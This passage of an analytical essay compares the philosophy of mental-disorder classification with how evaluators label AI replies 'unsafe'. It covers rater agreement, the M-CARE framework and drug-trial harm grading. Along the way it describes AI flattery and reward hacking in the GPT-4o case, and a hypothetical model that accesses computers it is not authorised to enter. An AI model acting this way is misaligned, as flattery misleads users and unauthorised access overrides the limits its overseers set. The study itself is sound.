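In 1999 Wakefield replied with 12 thought experiments about conditions that look alike but are classified differently. For example, a child who can't read because of a brain impairment has a disorder, while one who has never been taught to read does not. He argued that resemblance to a typical case couldn't explain the difference. Lilienfeld and Marino answered that people also compare features they can't see. They said the typical sick person has "something wrong with the body or mind that needs to be fixed", and people infer this about the first child but not the second.

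After this exchange, both sides agreed that people who call a condition a disorder usually believe something has gone wrong inside the person. They still disagreed about whether evolution determines what counts as going wrong, and so about whether disputes over borderline cases have a correct answer. The students' judgments about Carlos fit either view.

One result of that experiment counts a little against Lilienfeld and Marino. They expect judgments of disorder to depend considerably on whether people think a condition needs treatment, and they cite a 1979 study by Campbell, Scadding and Roberts, which asked doctors, other academics and students which conditions were diseases. The most consistent predictor of their answers was how important a doctor was in diagnosing and treating the condition. Yet in the experiment, almost all the students thought Carlos needed professional help when he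 was only protecting himself from a gang, and very few thought he had a disorder. Lilienfeld and Marino can reply that they never claimed needing treatment was enough to make a condition a disorder.

They also acknowledge that a concept can have typical examples and still have an exact definition. People consider 3 a better example of an odd number than 109, though both are equally odd. Similarly, "unsafe" could still have an exact definition even if raters consider a bomb recipe a better example of an unsafe reply than flattery.

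Partial overlap between concepts is a serious problem for the second step of the argument. Suppose a developer's typical example of an unsafe reply is a bomb recipe, while a nurse's is a reply that encourages a teenager to starve herself. Each will call both replies unsafe. But the reply to the widower is more like the nurse's example than the developer's, so she may mark it unsafe when he doesn't. Their agreement about the clear cases would not have predicted this disagreement.

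### Whether a disorder has to be harmful

Specialists can agree about nearly every patient and still disagree about whether harm is part of the concept of disorder. Boorse (2024) defines a pathological condition as one in which some part of the body or mind functions below the normal range for the person's species, sex and age, whether or not the condition is harmful. Wakefield (2014) also requires harm, and supports this with medical examples of dysfunctions that people don't consider disorders.

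If a small patch of skin on a man's back stops making pigment and nobody ever notices, the patch is probably pathological by Boorse's definition but is not a disorder by Wakefield's, which requires harm. Both definitions cover cancer and schizophrenia, which involve harm and dysfunction. Wakefield also argues that only a harm requirement can explain why American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, but Boorse rejects this argument.

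### What clinicians and laypeople believe

Ahn, Flanagan and colleagues (2006) found in *Beliefs About Essences and the Reality of Mental Disorders* that clinicians were less likely than people without clinical training to think that each mental disorder has a single cause shared by everyone who has it. This is some evidence against the idea that clinicians agree because they believe in hidden causes. Both groups also believed less strongly in underlying essences for mental disorders than for medical ones.

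This is evidence against one kind of essentialism, but Wakefield's account doesn't depend on it. A clinician can believe that something has failed in each of her depressed patients without believing that the same thing has failed in all of them. Similarly, an engineer might think that every unsafe model has a fault but expect the fault to differ from model to model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* distinguishes the common-sense understanding of mental disorder from the medical one. In *What Is a Mental Disorder?*, Tse and Haslam (2023) asked Americans to judge short descriptions of 37 disorders from the psychiatric manual DSM-5 and 24 other conditions, including bad habits and character flaws. People tended to call a condition a disorder if they thought it was distressing, disabling, rare and abnormal. Their judgments matched the manual only loosely.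 Experts and the public can therefore apply a word to different cases even in a field with an official list, though part of the mismatch may come from different beliefs about what the conditions are like.

In *What is mental health and disorder?*, Varga and Latham (2024) ran the kind of experiment Faucher had called for. Participants read about Katie, who can't make slow, deliberate decisions. In every version, her condition was unusual and interfered with normal functioning. The versions differed in whether the condition came from her genes or her upbringing, whether it led to good or bad results for her, whether she valued it, and whether the people around her did.

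The more participants saw Katie's condition as a dysfunction, the more they saw it as a disorder, as Wakefield would expect. Its source also affected their judgements of disorder. But Katie's own attitude and the results of her condition affected whether participants saw a dysfunction. Varga and Latham consider this a strong challenge to the view that dysfunction is a matter of fact, independent of anyone's values.

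This problem also affects vignettes about AI. Suppose a model enters a firm's computer that is not on the list of computers it may enter. In one version it copies the firm's customer addresses, and in another it finds a security hole and warns the firm. If people call the first model faulty and the second sound, even though both ignored the list in the same way, their beliefs about whether a model is faulty depend partly on what they think of the outcome. Researchers could not then treat causal beliefs and judgements of harm as separate explanations of a label.

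People also separate applying a label from deciding what to do about the thing labelled. *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire* (Varga, Latham and Stegenga, 2025) found that the cause of a condition influenced whether participants judged it a disorder, while the affected person's attitude to it influenced whether participants thought doctors should treat it.

### How reliable the diagnoses are

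In field trials for DSM-5, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient and each made a diagnosis. Regier, Narrow and colleagues reported the clinicians' agreement in 2013 using kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. A few diagnoses had even lower values.

The low figures seem to contradict the claim that clinicians classify cases alike. But the trials asked mainly *which* disorder a patient had, and clinicians can disagree about that while agreeing that the patient has one. Suppose that two clinicians see 100 patients. Each diagnoses anxiety in 50 and depression in the other 50, and they choose the same diagnosis for 60 patients. Chance alone would give 50 matches, so kappa is

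(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

Yet they agree that all 100 patients have a disorder. Evaluators could similarly disagree about whether a reply belongs under "self-harm" or "dangerous advice" and still agree that it is unsafe.

The high figures don't show that clinicians share a concept either. Dementia has relatively clear signs, such as failing memory, which clinicians can check with standard tests. Two clinicians with different ideas of what a disorder is could still make the same diagnosis by following the manual's criteria.

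### Agreement about dysfunction, not harm

Carlos and Judy were in serious trouble in every version of their stories, so the participants only had to decide whether something inside the young person had gone wrong. Their agreement is some evidence of how people might judge a faulty model, but little evidence of whether they would agree that the widower was harmed.

Wakefield's own work has the same gap. *Harmless Dysfunctions and the Problem of Normal Variation* (2021) quotes him admitting that he had explored the value element less thoroughly than the factual one, and *On Harm* (2021), by the philosopher Rachel Cooper, makes much the same criticism.

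People may also agree less about harm than about disorder. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, observes that what harms people seems to vary much more from person to person than what counts as a disorder. Losing the use of a finger might end a pianist's career and barely trouble a singer, but both have something wrong with their hand.

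Wakefield can reply that he judges harm by the standards of a culture, not by each person's preferences. This approach works best when patient and clinician belong to the same culture. But a companion chatbot may have users in fifty countries, and Ruth and Lena disagree about dependence even though they work for the same company.

The two fields also differ in who is harmed. In Wakefield's definition, a disorder harms the person who has it. Dussault (2021), in *Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis of disorder and the problem of defining harm*, argues that the definition therefore can't apply to plants, fungi and other organisms that feel nothing. If so, it also can't apply to an AI model that has no well-being. We could extend it to cover harm to other people, as we do when we call a car's brakes dangerous. But then we would have to decide whether the sister's loss counts as well as the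 widower's, and the psychiatric experiments didn't test anything like that.

### A clinical manual for AI models

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes describing AI misbehaviour as medical case reports. Each report has 13 sections, including the original complaint, a diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and possible treatments. It also assesses the model on four axes, adapted from an older edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual: what training built into the model, what role its instructions gave it, whether these conflicted, and what situation it was in.

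One of the 20 cases looks like an example of black box agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise ordinary remarks and endorse false ones. The company withdrew the update within days. Jeong writes that everyone agreed something had gone wrong, but different people called it sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted) or over-optimisation.

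But the case doesn't show that people shared a concept of harm or safety. One user may have found the flattery irritating, while another feared it would encourage somebody's delusions. Both would say something had gone wrong, but only the second would necessarily call the model unsafe. None of the four axes records who was harmed or how badly, so two people could agree on every axis and still disagree about the harm. M-CARE does grade some cases from mild to severe, but those grades measure how far instructions changed the model's behaviour.

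M-CARE also sorts cases by cause instead of by behaviour. Jeong's reason is that two models may both make things up but need different remedies, because one has false information in its training data and the other has instructions that press it to answer. Sorting by cause makes sense for repairs, but evaluators who disagree about a cause will give different diagnoses, even if they mean the same thing by every word.

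The evidence for the categories is thin. Eight of the 20 cases come from a single AI agent that reported on its own behaviour, and Jeong acknowledges that four of the conditions found in that agent might be aspects of a single condition. One research group documented all 20 cases, and nobody has independently replicated any. Researchers could test whether the categories are reliable by removing the diagnoses from the reports and asking developers and outside evaluators to supply their own. They should also ask both groups how much harm each model did, because M-CARE doesn't include that question.

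### A baseline without evolution

Nothing in an AI model has an evolved function, so we need another standard for saying that it has malfunctioned. The designers' intentions are the obvious candidate. For example, a kettle that won't boil water is broken because somebody made it to boil water.

For AI models, people can disagree about which intention counts. In Jeong's main experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Without special instructions, they cooperated about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told one copy to win and be aggressive and the other never to lose, the figure fell to about 20 per cent. The copy told to win won six matches in ten, up from one in ten without the instructions. But the two copies together earned six points for each round of mutual cooperation and only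 two for each round of mutual betrayal.

M-CARE classes the change as a pathology, but someone who wanted an aggressive player could say the model worked as intended. Someone who takes cooperation as the model's normal behaviour will see a failure, and so may someone who cares about the joint score. All three could agree on what the model did and why, and still disagree about whether it malfunctioned.

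Training complicates the choice further because, like natural selection, it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. According to Jeong, the training signal for the GPT-4o update gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction. The model's flattery was a failure when measured against what OpenAI wanted. But if a behaviour's function is whatever training rewarded it for, the flattery was performing its function, just as vomiting does after food poisoning.

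Khlaaf points out that a model can also be unsafe while doing exactly what its designers intended. We could still call this a malfunction by saying they should have intended something else, but then "malfunction" would express a view about what companies owe their users, and we would again be disagreeing about values.

AI models have no evolved function, but this only partly weakens the argument from psychiatry. If Fagerberg is right, people need only a vague idea that something has gone wrong inside a person to apply "disorder", and they could have an equally vague idea about a model. For a model, though, there is no fact about natural function that could settle their disputes, even in principle.

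### Training and interests

The students who judged Carlos and Judy may have agreed because their course on DSM-IV had taught them that conduct disorder requires an internal dysfunction. In Wakefield's defense, the manual's formal criteria did not include this rule, and participants in Varga and Latham's study also connected disorder with dysfunction, so professional training probably isn't the whole explanation.

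But training may well make people agree more often about particular cases. Developers, lawyers and newspaper readers have no common manual, and even the published taxonomies of AI harms differ. So we should expect these groups to agree less than clinicians do, whether or not they share a concept.

Some people who use AI risk labels also gain or lose by them. A developer loses, for example, when a "High" grade delays a release. Psychiatry has similar pressures, since a diagnosis can determine whether an insurer pays for treatment. Lilienfeld and Marino think that social and political considerations mattered at least as much as science in settling many arguments about what to include in psychiatry's diagnostic manual.

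Such interests can change the label someone uses without changing what they mean by it. Suppose a developer anonymously labels two identical incidents, one at her own company and one at an invented competitor. If she calls only the competitor's model unsafe, the difference is better evidence of loyalty to her company than of what she means by "unsafe".

Professionals can also agree among themselves while leaving out the people they classify. Greenberg (2025) complains that the debate over defining mental disorder excludes survivors of psychiatric institutions and activists in the mad pride movement, although its results affect them most. Even if developers and evaluators share a concept of harm, bereaved users might not share it.

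### Drug trials grade harm and cause separately

Investigators in drug trials deal with a similar problem without first agreeing on what a single word like "unsafe" means. They record *adverse events*, meaning any unwelcome medical change in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it. They grade each event's severity and separately judge whether the drug caused it. A participant who breaks a leg in a car crash has had a severe event that the drug probably didn't cause.

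In cancer trials, investigators commonly grade the severity of adverse events from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), with a written description of each grade. *Reliability of Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Clinicians* (Atkinson et al., 2012) compared the grades that two clinicians gave each of 393 cancer patients, on average about an hour apart. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.46 for vomiting to 0.71 for nerve damage. The clinicians agreed more than the three psychiatrists did about chatbot replies, but still only moderately. Patients may have told the two clinicians different things, so the figures don't show how much the clinicians disagreed about what "severe" means.

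*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) replaced general impressions of whether a drug caused a reaction with ten questions. A suspected reaction gets 2 points if it began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved when they stopped, and 2 if it returned when they started again. It gets another 2 if nothing else could explain it, but loses 1 if something else could. A rash that meets the first three conditions and has no other explanation scores 7, which counts as "probable" (5 to 8). If a new washing powder could also explain the rash, the score would be 4, which counts as "possible" (1 to 4).

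Six doctors and pharmacists used both methods on 63 suspected reactions. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 when they relied on general impressions and from 0.69 to 0.86 when they used the questions. Their training and the cases were the same both times, so much of their disagreement without the questions probably came from how they weighed the evidence. But the questions could also lead raters to agree on a wrong answer, because everyone has to give each piece of evidence the same weight.

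Researchers can borrow this approach for AI. Jeong's experiment already compares behaviour with and without an instruction, much as a doctor might stop a drug to see whether a rash clears. Drug companies, like AI companies, have a lot to gain from favourable results. Many drug trials limit the influence of that interest by not telling the people who grade events which participants received the drug. AI researchers can similarly hide from graders which company's chatbot wrote a reply.

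A trial doesn't have to settle what harm is, because nearly everyone agrees that vomiting is bad. An AI version would need to let raters say that an outcome was no harm at all. Suppose that, six months later, the widower rings his sister once a month instead of once a week. The four raters might then answer as follows:

| Rater | Original label | How bad is the lost contact? | Did the chatbot cause it? |
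|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Unsafe | Moderate | Probably |
| Omar | Safe | Moderate | Doubtful: he blames grief |
| Lena | Safe | No harm | Probably |
| Piotr | Safe | Mild | Probably |

Omar, Lena and Piotr gave the same label, but their separate answers now show where each of them disagrees with Ruth.
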